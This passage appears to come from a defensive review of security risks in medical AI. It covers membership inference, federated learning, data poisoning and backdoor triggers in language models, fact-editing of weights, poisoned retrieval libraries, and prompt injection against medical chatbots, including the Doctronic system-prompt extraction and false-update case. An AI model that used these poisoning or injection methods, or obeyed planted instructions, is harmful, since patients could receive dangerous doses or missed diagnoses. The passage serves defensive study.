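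The attack relies on models being slightly more confident about records they have already seen. An attacker who has a patient's X-ray submits it once and notes the model's confidence. They compare this with the confidence of reference models, which they have trained themselves or downloaded. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study published in *Nature* in June, calculate how exposed a single record is as

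AUC = Φ( (μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²) )

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and standard deviation of confidence among models trained on the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models trained without it. Φ converts the result into a probability. Confidence is measured as ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis.

Suppose that models trained without a patient's X-ray give that patient's diagnosis a probability of about 73%, and models trained with it give about 92%. On the formula's scale these are 1.0 and 2.5. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the AUC is 0.98, so a model trained on the X-ray would almost always give the diagnosis a higher probability than a model trained without it. If the gap were 0.1 instead of 1.5, the AUC would be 0.56, little better than guessing.

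Knolle and colleagues used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of skin photographs, retinal images, mammograms, ECGs and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients. Averaged over all records, the attack did little better than chance, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom it was nearly perfect.

Larger models exposed more people. On the skin photographs, nobody had an AUC of 0.95 or more with the smallest network, but about one in ten did with a large vision transformer. (That dataset doesn't identify patients, so the researchers counted each photograph as a separate person.)

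Under-represented groups were more exposed. Among the 1% of emergency records most vulnerable to the attack, patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared 126% more often than in the whole dataset, and Black patients 31% more often. Among the most vulnerable mammograms, those with findings suspicious for cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often as expected, although the models were trained only to judge breast density. This is probably because a model can learn common cases from shared patterns but has to memorise rare ones. The unusual patients that a median tends to ignore are therefore also the most at risk when a model does learn from them.

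The near-perfect results show what an attacker with very good reference models could do. In a more realistic test, Knolle and colleagues attacked two public chest X-ray models using one downloaded reference model and no special hardware. The overall AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. Even these scores may be partly due to differences between hospitals, because the patients in the training data came from different hospitals than the patients outside it.

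*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) argues that detecting membership is not in itself a privacy harm, because the attacker must already know a lot about the patient. This is a fair point about a model trained on everyone who visited a hospital, but it is weaker for a model trained only on cancer patients, where membership reveals the diagnosis. The attacker also may not need the full record. When Knolle and colleagues used only age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, some emergency patients remained highly exposed.

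Memorisation can harm patients even without an attacker. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) found that training on a patient's old records shifts a model's predictions on that patient's later records, even after their health has changed. This may be because the model is recognising the patient instead of the disease.

Federated learning does not protect the finished model from attack. It also lets the server learn more than an outsider can, because the server receives each hospital's updates. Raggio and colleagues used those updates to tell whether a particular hospital had trained its model on a given pair of scans, with AUCs from 0.92 to 0.99. Attempts to reconstruct the scans produced only rough outlines of the head.

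### How privacy protections hide an attacker

Secure aggregation stops the server from reading individual updates. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret number, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. If the first two hospitals in the example choose 37, the server receives 38.0 and −35.9 instead of 1.0 and 1.1. The secret numbers cancel when the server adds up the updates.

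With secure aggregation, the attack's AUCs in Raggio and colleagues' experiment fell to between 0.23 and 0.56, and the synthetic scans were as good as before. The researchers call this close to random, but an attacker who knew to reverse the guesses would turn the 0.23 into 0.77. The 0.23 came from a hospital with only 15 patients, so it may be chance, but the test needs repeating.

The same masking also protects anyone who sends a poisoned update. In the five-hospital example, the server can recover only the sum of the updates, −6.0. It can calculate the average, −1.2, but it can't calculate the median or identify who sent −10. Raggio and colleagues tested secure aggregation and the median separately, so their good results for each don't show that hospitals can use both at once.

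One compromise is to mask updates within small groups and take the median of the group totals. Six hospitals in three pairs would give three totals, so the median would limit the influence of one bad pair, including the attacker's honest partner. Four hospitals in pairs would give only two totals, whose median is their average, so an attacker could still skew the result.

With differential privacy, training software limits how much any one record can change the model and adds random noise. The simplest form guarantees that including a record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. With ε at 1, the factor is about 2.7. If a patient contributed four records, the guarantee for that patient weakens to an ε of 4 and a factor of about 55. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients were more exposed than the guarantee for single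 records implied, and recommend applying the guarantee to each patient rather than each record.

The noise can reduce accuracy and interfere with robust aggregation. In *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026), a quarter of the participants were malicious. Accuracy was 84% without an attack. Under attack, plain averaging gave 65% to 68%, with or without noise. A robust rule raised accuracy to 76.7%, but adding noise lowered it to about 65%, because the rule has to sort the updates and noise scrambles their order. Knolle and colleagues are more optimistic about accuracy, citing research in which strong privacy barely reduced it, but that research did not involve malicious participants.

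Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals had not widely adopted differential privacy. In a press release from the Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2026), the researchers also recommend measuring the risk to each patient before releasing a model and strictly controlling who can use it. Limiting the number of queries would protect patients much less, since the attack may need only one query about its target.

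### Does privacy law delay the detection of poisoning?

*Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* argues that HIPAA and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, substantially delay detection of poisoning. In its federated pathology scenario, part of the delay arises because hospitals cannot inspect each other's data or updates. It also warns of delays of 12 to 24 months in the European Health Data Space, which is meant to connect health data across 27 countries.

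The paper only estimates the delays. It does not compare how quickly hospitals find poisoning under stricter and looser privacy rules, which would be needed to test the claim. It also attributes the problem in its federated scenario to the law, though this is partly a design choice, because neither HIPAA nor the GDPR requires secure aggregation.

Audits can be lawful. The paper itself cites provisions in both laws that allow hospitals to process patient data for health care operations and legitimate security interests. HIPAA's Security Rule even requires hospitals to protect records from improper alteration, which is hard to do without checking for it. Hospitals still have to document the reasons for an audit and agree on who may see what. That could easily delay the audit by months if they start only after they suspect an attack.

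Hospitals can do most of the work of guarding a shared model before training begins. Each hospital can audit its own labels and share only the results, so no patient record has to leave the hospital. Each can also keep a copy of every update it sends and give an independent auditor a hash of that copy. If the shared model later starts missing cancers, the auditor can ask for the copies from the suspect rounds, check them against the hashes, and confirm that they add up to the total the server recorded. Because updates can reveal who was in the training data, the agreement between the hospitals should let the auditor open only the copies from those rounds and require the auditor to delete them afterwards.

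## Checking the text that medical language models learn from and look up

Unlike hospitals that train a model together, developers of large language models don't know who contributed most of their training text, which they collect from an enormous number of web pages. False medical text can reach a model at four points, some of which a hospital can inspect much more easily than others.

### Four points of entry

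In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with good answers. The result is a file of weights, the numbers that training has adjusted. With retrieval, software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input.

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | What a hospital can inspect | How to undo the damage |
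|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | A web page that the developer will collect | Usually only the developer's description of its sources | Change to another model |
| Fine-tuning examples | A role in supplying or grading examples | Everything, if the hospital does its own fine-tuning | Remove the examples and fine-tune a trusted model again |
| Weights | A copy of the model and somewhere to publish the altered version | The file's hash | Reinstall a trusted copy |
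| Retrieved documents | Permission to add to the library, or control of a page it copies | Every document | Delete or restore the document |

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* warns that hospitals can mistake a fault planted in a model before installation for an attack on the running system. Staff might then look for an intruder or for instructions planted in a patient's record.

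### One million tokens in 100 billion

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used. Most of the medical terms in The Pile come from PubMed, the US database of biomedical papers, but a significant share comes from Common Crawl, which collects ordinary web pages. An attacker can get false text into Common Crawl without breaking into any system. NYU Langone, where the team works, describes hiding a false article in a web page's code, where visitors won't see it but software that collects pages will still copy it.

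*It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, Kowatek's repost of a news report, describes a study of 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. The researchers had GPT-3.5 write false articles about some topics and kept others as controls. They got past the model's safeguards with little effort, and 50,000 articles cost less than $100.

The researchers trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model had clean data, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for the other six. Reviewers then read hundreds of passages that the models wrote in response to medical prompts. The poisoned models wrote more harmful text about the attacked topics and, to the researchers' surprise, about other topics too.

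The team also trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, using smaller doses. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful answers was 0.001% of the tokens. In a collection of 100 billion tokens, that is

100,000,000,000 × 0.00001 = 1,000,000 tokens

The false articles averaged 600 tokens, so a million tokens is about 1,700 articles. At the researchers' prices, they would cost less than $4.

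The effect at this dose was small. Babatunde Carew, a physician who summarised the study, reports about 5% more inaccurate responses (P = 0.038). If the poisoning had no effect, a difference at least this large would still appear about four times in 100. The study also used only one collection of text, so the result suggests that small doses can matter but does not establish 0.001% as a threshold for other models.

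Standard tests did not reveal the damage. The poisoned models matched the clean ones on two general language tests, LAMBADA and HellaSwag, and on four sets of medical questions: MedQA, PubMedQA, MedMCQA and the medical parts of MMLU. These tests cover a wide range of subjects, so probably few of their questions touched the attacked topics.

Three attempted repairs also failed to reduce harmful answers significantly. The researchers told the model to follow evidence-based medicine, gave it relevant abstracts from a library of 23 million, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned version on 16,407 medical questions and answers. Alber and colleagues' supplementary material cautions that these models had not learned to follow instructions, so the repairs might work better on a finished chatbot. (NYU Langone's account says that the team put misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, but the supplement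 describes poisoning only models that the team had trained itself.)

### What 250 documents did

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether it takes more poisoned documents to attack a larger model. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens.

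With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

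None of this shows that 250 documents can teach a model a false fact about a drug. No genuine text teaches the model what should follow a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else, but a false dose for a common drug has to compete with every correct statement of that dose. The number of false documents needed therefore probably depends on how often the correct dose appears. Souly and colleagues tested no medical facts or images, so their result can't support the earlier scenario in which an insider adds 250 corrupted scans to a million, although experiments on imaging backdoors do show that small numbers can be enough.

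The backdoors might also fade before anyone uses the model. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, and the researchers did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### Poisoned fine-tuning

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks on the fine-tuning stage. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 summaries of hospital discharge notes, paired with false advice and plausible reasons for it, and kept another 200 summaries for testing. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models made each recommendation for the test patients.

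| Recommendation | GPT-4o, clean → poisoned | Llama-3.3 70B, clean → poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% → 20.4% | 100% → 12.9% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 0.5% → 60.2% | 5.5% → 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% → 92.0% | 73.6% → 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% → 97.0% | 46.8% → 98.0% |

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that poisoned and clean versions of GPT-4o did similarly well on medical benchmarks. That is mostly right, but the version poisoned with drug advice scored 6.5 points lower than the clean version on PubMedQA, and the version poisoned to discourage vaccination scored 3.7 points lower on MedMCQA. Both gaps are more than three times their standard error. A hospital would be unlikely to notice them, because it would have no clean version to compare against.

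Counting how often the model recommended the vaccine would have exposed the attack immediately, because the attack needed no trigger and lowered the rate by about 80 percentage points. The hospital has to compare the model's recommendations with the right answer for each patient, or compare its rate with that of an earlier version of the same model. Comparing different models could mislead the hospital, because Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for only 8% of patients before any tampering.

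The researchers also looked for signs of poisoning in the models' weights. Fine-tuning on poisoned examples changed the weights more than fine-tuning on clean ones, but a hospital with a single model can't tell whether its weights are unusually large. Shrinking the largest weights cut the attack's success rate for unnecessary X-rays from 100% to 72% and helped less with some other tasks.

Rewording the input worked better at first, lowering the attack's success rate by an average of 43 percentage points on GPT-4o and 17 on Llama-3.3. When the attacker included reworded inputs in the poisoned training data, the reduction shrank to about 10 points on GPT-4o and disappeared on Llama-3.3.

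### Whether the number or the share matters

Meta trained Llama-3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. If an attacker needs to poison 0.001% of the training text, attacking a model of that size would take about 150 million tokens, or 250,000 articles of the length that Alber and colleagues used. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of articles, however much text the model trains on, 1,700 might be enough. Only some of the experiments can distinguish between these two possibilities.

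| Experiment | What the researchers varied | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Alber and colleagues, pretraining | The share of false text, with the total fixed for each model size | Nothing either way, because number and share rose together |
| *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks*, fine-tuning | The share of false examples in a fixed set | More poison had more effect, but number and share rose together |
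| Souly and colleagues, both stages | The amount of clean text for a given number of poisoned samples | The number mattered far more than the share |
| Clarke and colleagues, fine-tuning | The amount of clean data, with the number of poisoned samples fixed | Clean data of the right kind made the backdoor stronger |

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits. They added a white patch to 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". The network then classified 9.8% of other patched digits as "7". Surprisingly, when they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%.

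They found the same effect in a language model, Qwen3-8B. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on those lists never answered in German. After they added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users to the training data, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

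Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show which feature matters. The German habit could belong to the number task or to the name. Clean examples of the same task without the name rule out the task, so the model connects the habit with the name. They express this with a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qm))

Here n is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the two kinds match, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how hard it is for training to link the habit to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean examples.

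The formula also helps to reconcile these results with those of Souly and colleagues. With plenty of matching clean data, the last term is close to zero, so L depends almost entirely on n, the number of poisoned examples. All of Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs included a lot of clean text. The match is only suggestive, because Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned small models, tested nothing medical, and present the formula as a simplified hypothesis. The effect also weakened in their experiments when the average training batch contained fewer than one poisoned example.

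So testing a new batch of data by itself can falsely reassure a developer. Suppose a contractor's clinical notes all begin with the same header and recommend too many scans. A model trained only on that batch might look normal, but when the developer mixes in similar notes from other contractors, the header could become a trigger. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing such marks of origin before mixing sources, though they haven't tested this. The developer should also test the model trained on the final mixture, with and without each contractor's header.

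### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who has a copy of the model can edit its weights directly, without false training text. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed single facts by editing one layer, about 1.1% of the weights. In that layer, a table of weights, W, turns k, a list of numbers representing a subject, into v, a list representing what the model associates with that subject. If k represents insulin, v might represent treating high blood sugar.

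The attacker first finds the list v′ that makes the false statement most likely, then changes the table. Leaving out a correction for how the subjects' numbers vary, the change is

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v′, so the model now has the false association. For a subject whose vector is orthogonal to k, the added part comes to zero and the old association remains. Such an edit can therefore change one fact and leave the rest of the model's knowledge almost untouched.

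The researchers tried this with 1,025 false biomedical statements. The edited models became more likely to complete a sentence with the false claim, even when the researchers reworded the question. The models also used the false claims in longer answers. Their perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, did not change. In a separate test based on US medical licensing questions, an edited version of Llama-3 8B gave a different answer from the original model 36% of the time.

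Editing also worked better than fine-tuning the same model on the false statements. A smaller study of breast cancer, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, likewise found that standard measures hardly distinguished poisoned or edited models from a clean one. Han and colleagues edited only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to much larger ones. But a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers may well choose a small public model, and an attacker could publish an edited copy under a convincing name.

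### Poisoned retrieval libraries

Retrieval allows a hospital or an attacker to change the information a model uses without retraining it. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that look up similar medical images along with their reports. Their attacker knew only roughly what kinds of images the system's library held, whereas earlier attacks often assumed that the attacker knew what users would ask.

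The researchers grouped typical images into 40 clusters and made one poisoned entry for each, so less than 1% of the library was false. They altered each entry's image by at most 16 grey levels out of 255 to make its internal representation resemble the centre of its cluster, which made the system more likely to retrieve it. They then had a language model rewrite its report to be wrong but clinically plausible, because models tend to reject or correct obvious errors.

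Across five models and five datasets, the attack reduced performance by an average of 8.78% compared with a clean library. The effect was larger on questions for which the system retrieved a poisoned entry. The table shows GPT-5's accuracy on yes-or-no questions about one set of chest X-rays, converted from a scale on which guessing scores zero.

| Library | GPT-5's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
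| Clean | 87% |
| Poisoned, all questions | 82–83% |
| Poisoned, questions that retrieved a false entry | 75% |

The questions in the last row may have been harder than average, so the false entries may not account for the whole drop. The system also looked up only one entry per question in these tests. Looking up several would give the model some genuine evidence alongside a false report, but would also give a poisoned entry more chances to appear.

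Filters that looked for unusual images, unusual text or reports that didn't fit their images barely reduced how often the system retrieved the false entries. Other checks compare the documents after retrieval. In tests on text libraries, *GuardRAG* (2026) found that documents planted for the same question were closer to each other than to genuine documents in 896 of 900 cases. Software can therefore group the results and remove a suspicious cluster.

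An attacker can keep false passages from forming a cluster. *CamoDocs* (2026) disguises them by mixing them with harmless ones, and *ToxicRAG* (2026) needs only one document per question, which leaves nothing for that document to cluster with. A hospital with a library of a few hundred drug guidelines could have a pharmacist approve every change, which is simpler than any of these filters.

### Checking claims against known facts

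Alber and colleagues proposed checking a model's output instead of its training data. Their screen uses GPT-4 to break each passage into short claims made up of a subject, a relationship and an object, such as a drug, "may treat" and a disease. Software then looks for each claim in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 medical relationships between 21,706 concepts. The software allows for synonyms and for words such as "not", and flags a passage if the graph doesn't support its claims.

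The screen caught 91.9% of harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. Its accuracy was 78.1%, and its F1 score was 85.7%. These figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful, and that the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

As with forged scans, most alarms in a hospital would be false. If 50 of every 1,000 draft notes contained a harmful claim, the screen would catch 46 and flag about 536 harmless notes, so about 1 alarm in 13 would be correct.

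Many false alarms probably come from true statements that are missing from the graph. When the researchers tried the UMLS, a large US government collection of medical vocabularies, it contained only about 11% of the true relationships they tested. The graph they chose can also contain errors, because software built it from published papers.

Asking another language model to judge the answers may be no better. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* reports that GPT-4 was less than 1% accurate at telling clean answers from malicious ones. Guessing would be right half the time if both kinds were equally common, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised almost none of the malicious answers. A narrower check would be more practical, with software comparing only the doses, interactions and contraindications in a draft against the hospital's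 own drug list, which pharmacists already keep up to date.

### Checks for the example hospital

A hospital that uses a language model to draft discharge notes and look up drug guidelines can fully control which documents the model searches. It should start with a list of permitted sources, because a document's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is true. Swedish researchers invented a disease and planted traces of it online, and leading chatbots repeated it as fact, according to ta3's *AI naletela na vymyslenú chorobu a rozdávala zdravotné rady* (2026). The American Council on Science and Health's *Should you trust an AI doctor?* (2026) adds that the disease also appeared in the scientific literature, despite clues that it was fake, such as a laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise. A list that permits any published paper would therefore be too broad.

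The library should also keep every version of each guideline, with its hash, its source and the name of the person who approved it. If the software records which versions it used for each draft, staff who find a false guideline can restore the earlier version, trace the patients whose notes relied on the false one, and correct those notes.

Pharmacists and doctors can test the model itself by writing a few hundred questions with agreed answers and running them before installation and after every update. The questions should concentrate on facts that could kill a patient if wrong, or that someone could profit from changing, because if an attacker has altered one fact out of 10,000, a random sample of 200 has only a 2% chance of including it. Each question needs several wordings, and the hospital should keep the questions private so that nobody can train a model to pass them. Even a good set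 will miss a backdoor if none of the questions contains its trigger.

Han and colleagues suggest comparing a hash of the model's weights with one from its official source, and keeping a permanent record of every change. They note that nobody has tested these measures extensively in practice. A matching hash does not rule out poisoned data in the developer's training set or an edit made before publication. Fine-tuning also changes the hash, so each approved version needs its own. Because an outside company runs this hospital's model, the contract should require the company to name the exact version in use, report its hash and give notice before changing it.

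If the model starts giving a wrong dose, staff can repeat the question with retrieval switched off. If the error disappears, they should look at the documents the model retrieved. If it remains, the company should check the hash of the installed model against the approved one. A mismatch means someone has changed the file. If the hashes match, the company can ask the same question of the version from before fine-tuning. A correct answer points to the fine-tuning examples. Otherwise, the error more likely comes from the original developer's model, which the hospital can replace but probably can't repair.

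## Testing medical chatbots and agents against planted instructions

A poisoned drug guideline gives a model false information. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the model in the same library or in any other text it reads.

### Why instructions and data get mixed up

When the example hospital's model drafts a discharge note, it receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the doctor's request, the patient's record and some drug guidelines. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part starts. Training makes the model tend to give the system prompt more weight, but nothing in the software enforces this. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the model knows but does not say* that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data.

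Programmers can send commands and data to a database separately, which keeps it from running a patient's name as a command, but a language model receives both through the same channel. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) notes that ordinary tampering with data can therefore turn into an injection attack.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would not protect a model from false information in the record. A line stating that specialists agreed on a certain drug contains no instruction, and the model should take such lines into account. If the line is false, it can mislead the model as it could mislead a doctor. Most defences would miss it because they check only for instructions.

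### Who plants the text

In a direct injection, users manipulate their own chat. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* treats jailbreaking, in which a user gets around safeguards with role-play or a fictional framing, as a related but distinct attack. In an indirect injection, a third party plants text in something the model will read later, without the user's knowledge. A patient who hides text in a message to the hospital is making an indirect attack, because the user is the doctor who later asks the model for a draft.

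A user who jailbreaks a chatbot mostly gets bad advice they asked for, and the supplier can limit their attempts or close their account. Planted instructions usually harm someone other than the attacker, and the supplier has no suspicious user to watch.

| Type of attack | What the text does | Where it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Open command | Tells the model to drop its task and give a set answer | Chat, document |
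| Assigned role | Gives the model a character who ignores medical evidence | Chat, document |
| Forged system message | Imitates the markers around the developer's instructions | End of a letter or message |
| False style guide | Asks for reassuring summaries without diagnoses | Middle of a discharge letter |
| False authority | Cites an invented study, guideline, alert or specialist | Record, retrieved document |
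| False update | Announces rules that supposedly changed after the model's training | Chat |
| Text in a picture | Carries any of these in faint or tiny lettering | Scan, video |

### The Doctronic case

In January 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a company that sells AI security tools, tested the public chatbot of Doctronic, a US telehealth company. According to Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, they got the chatbot to recite about 60 pages of its hidden instructions. They then gave it invented regulatory announcements dated after its June 2024 knowledge cutoff. The chatbot accepted that regulators had suspended COVID-19 vaccines and that the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin had tripled.

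The tripled dose also appeared, as the chatbot's own recommendation, in the summary that Doctronic's software writes for the physician before a video consultation. Mindgard found that the software stored this summary and added it to the instructions for the same user's later chats, so the false dose came back without a new attack.

Utah was then running a pilot in which a Doctronic system renewed some prescriptions without a doctor's direct sign-off. Doctronic and Utah's Office of AI Policy replied that Mindgard had not tested that system, as MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot* reports. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, said the pilot system can only renew existing prescriptions, from a list of 190 drugs, and that it checks doses against outside databases and refers anything unusual to a physician. Pavelle also told Axios that all Doctronic programs exclude controlled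 drugs such as OxyContin (*Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*). Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, said his company could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

If the pilot's limits work as Pavelle described, they are good protection against a tripled prescription, because a chat cannot rewrite a drug list held in ordinary software. They are weaker protection against a false summary. Pavelle described the attack as limited to a single session, which is hard to reconcile with a stored summary that affects later chats. Outside Utah, Doctronic relies on a physician to review each prescription, and that physician reads the false summary first. Mindgard requested no prescriptions, so its test does not show whether a physician would have acted on the false dose.

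The case also shows why a buyer should ask for a named security contact. Mindgard reported the faults on January 23, and Doctronic's support system automatically closed the ticket twice. Mindgard published its findings on March 3.

### Tests of medical advice

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Software added hidden text to the patient's third message in half of the 216 conversations. The text was adapted to the patient's situation for milder harms, such as recommending ginseng for diabetes. It cited invented studies or guidelines for the worst harms, such as recommending thalidomide in pregnancy.

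The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 controls. In 75 of the attacked conversations (69.4%), the bad advice was still there two messages later.

The study reports attack success rates of 100% for moderate harm, 93.3% for high harm and 91.7% for extreme harm. The last two figures seem to be swapped, because the study lists five extreme-harm scenarios, which at nine attacks each would make 45 attacks, but it reports 33 successes out of 36 for that category. Even if they are, attacks succeeded about as often when the advice could kill as when it was less harmful.

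The researchers then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five runs per model are too few to rank them, since four successes out of five are compatible with a true rate from about 28% to 99%.

In this second test, malicious code in the patient's browser altered the message before it reached the model. An attacker with that much control could instead change the answer on the patient's screen, which no improvement to the model would prevent. The results are more worrying for text that reaches a model through records and documents, where the attacker can't change the answer directly, but this study did not test attacks of that kind.

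### Text hidden in images and video

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, asked four models to describe 18 images, each showing a confirmed cancer. The images included CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, skin photographs, endoscopy and tissue slides. In 594 attacks, the researchers added text to the written request, the image itself or the preceding image, telling the model to report that the organ looked healthy.

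| Model | Cancers missed, no attack | Cancers missed, with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Even without an attack, these models missed so many cancers that no hospital should have relied on them to read scans. Faint lettering worked about as well as bold lettering on GPT-4o and Reka Core, but less well on the Claude models, perhaps because those models often failed to read it. Hidden lettering takes no calculation to make, unlike the faint patterns that fool image classifiers, but it is also easier to find. A hospital can raise an image's contrast, run text-recognition software over it, and flag any words that the scanner doesn't normally print.

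Clusmann and colleagues also tried telling the models to behave ethically and having a second copy of the model supervise the first. Neither defense helped three of the four models, but the ethical instruction cut successful attacks on the fourth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 64.8% to 27.8%. The supervising copy checked the same image for malicious content, so it was exposed to the same hidden text.

Planted text also misleads models that analyse video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 100 short surgical videos. The eight tasks included spotting bleeding, polyps and objects left in the patient. The table shows average accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

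| Model | No attack | Text injection | False text on screen throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

False text did less damage when it appeared only briefly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only to 0.71 when the text appeared near the start of the video, and to 0.73 when it appeared near the end. A surgical assistant could therefore compare its answers across separate stretches of video, though this wouldn't help if the text stayed on screen throughout.

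On ten videos with visible bleeding, a false message that there was none cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77%. On ten videos without bleeding, a false message that there was some cut Qwen's from 70% to 3%. Text disguised as ordinary device information misled o4-mini-high as often as an obvious message did. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably protect them. It raised Qwen's accuracy under attack from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

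### Counting harm as well as success

An attack can change a model's answer without making it severely harmful. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) graded answers from 13 open models on a scale from 0 to 4, counting 2 or more as a successful attack and 3 or more as severe harm. When the planted text was in the user's question, attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B succeeded 78% of the time and produced severely harmful answers 66% of the time. When the text was in a retrieved document, attacks succeeded 53% of the time but produced severely harmful answers only 8% of the time. A hospital that counted only successes would overestimate the danger from documents relative to direct attacks.

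These rates are rough because each model was tested on only about 130 attacks and another language model graded the results. More than a quarter of its grades were unreadable, and the researchers counted those as the worst outcome. That is a cautious choice for a safety test, but it can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

Simple defences had mixed effects. Telling the model to prioritise its system prompt over retrieved documents cut the rate of severe harm from document attacks on Qwen-2.5-72B from 7.8% to 1.6%, but raised the success rate of document attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 57.8% to 75.0%. With a combined defence, Meditron-70B, a medical model, refused 33.6% of harmless questions, up from 16.0%.

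### Several agents reading one record

Some medical systems have several language models, called agents, discuss a case as a team of specialists would. This might offer protection, because one agent could catch another's mistake. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested two such systems, MDAgents and MedAgents, against single models. They took 591 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing questions, and added to each case a passage arguing for a wrong answer. Two of their eight attacks used instructions to the model, and six used persuasion.

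With Llama-3.3-70B, the attack changed 61% of MDAgents' correct answers to the attacker's answer, compared with 52% for a single model. With Qwen3.8-27B, the rates were 27% for MDAgents, 22% for MedAgents and 29% for a single model.

A vote among agents helps only when they make different mistakes. If five agents each have a 30% chance of being wrong and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time. If one planted passage causes all the mistakes, the agents are all wrong at the same time, so the majority is wrong 30% of the time. In MDAgents with Llama, most of the team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and in almost two-thirds with one.

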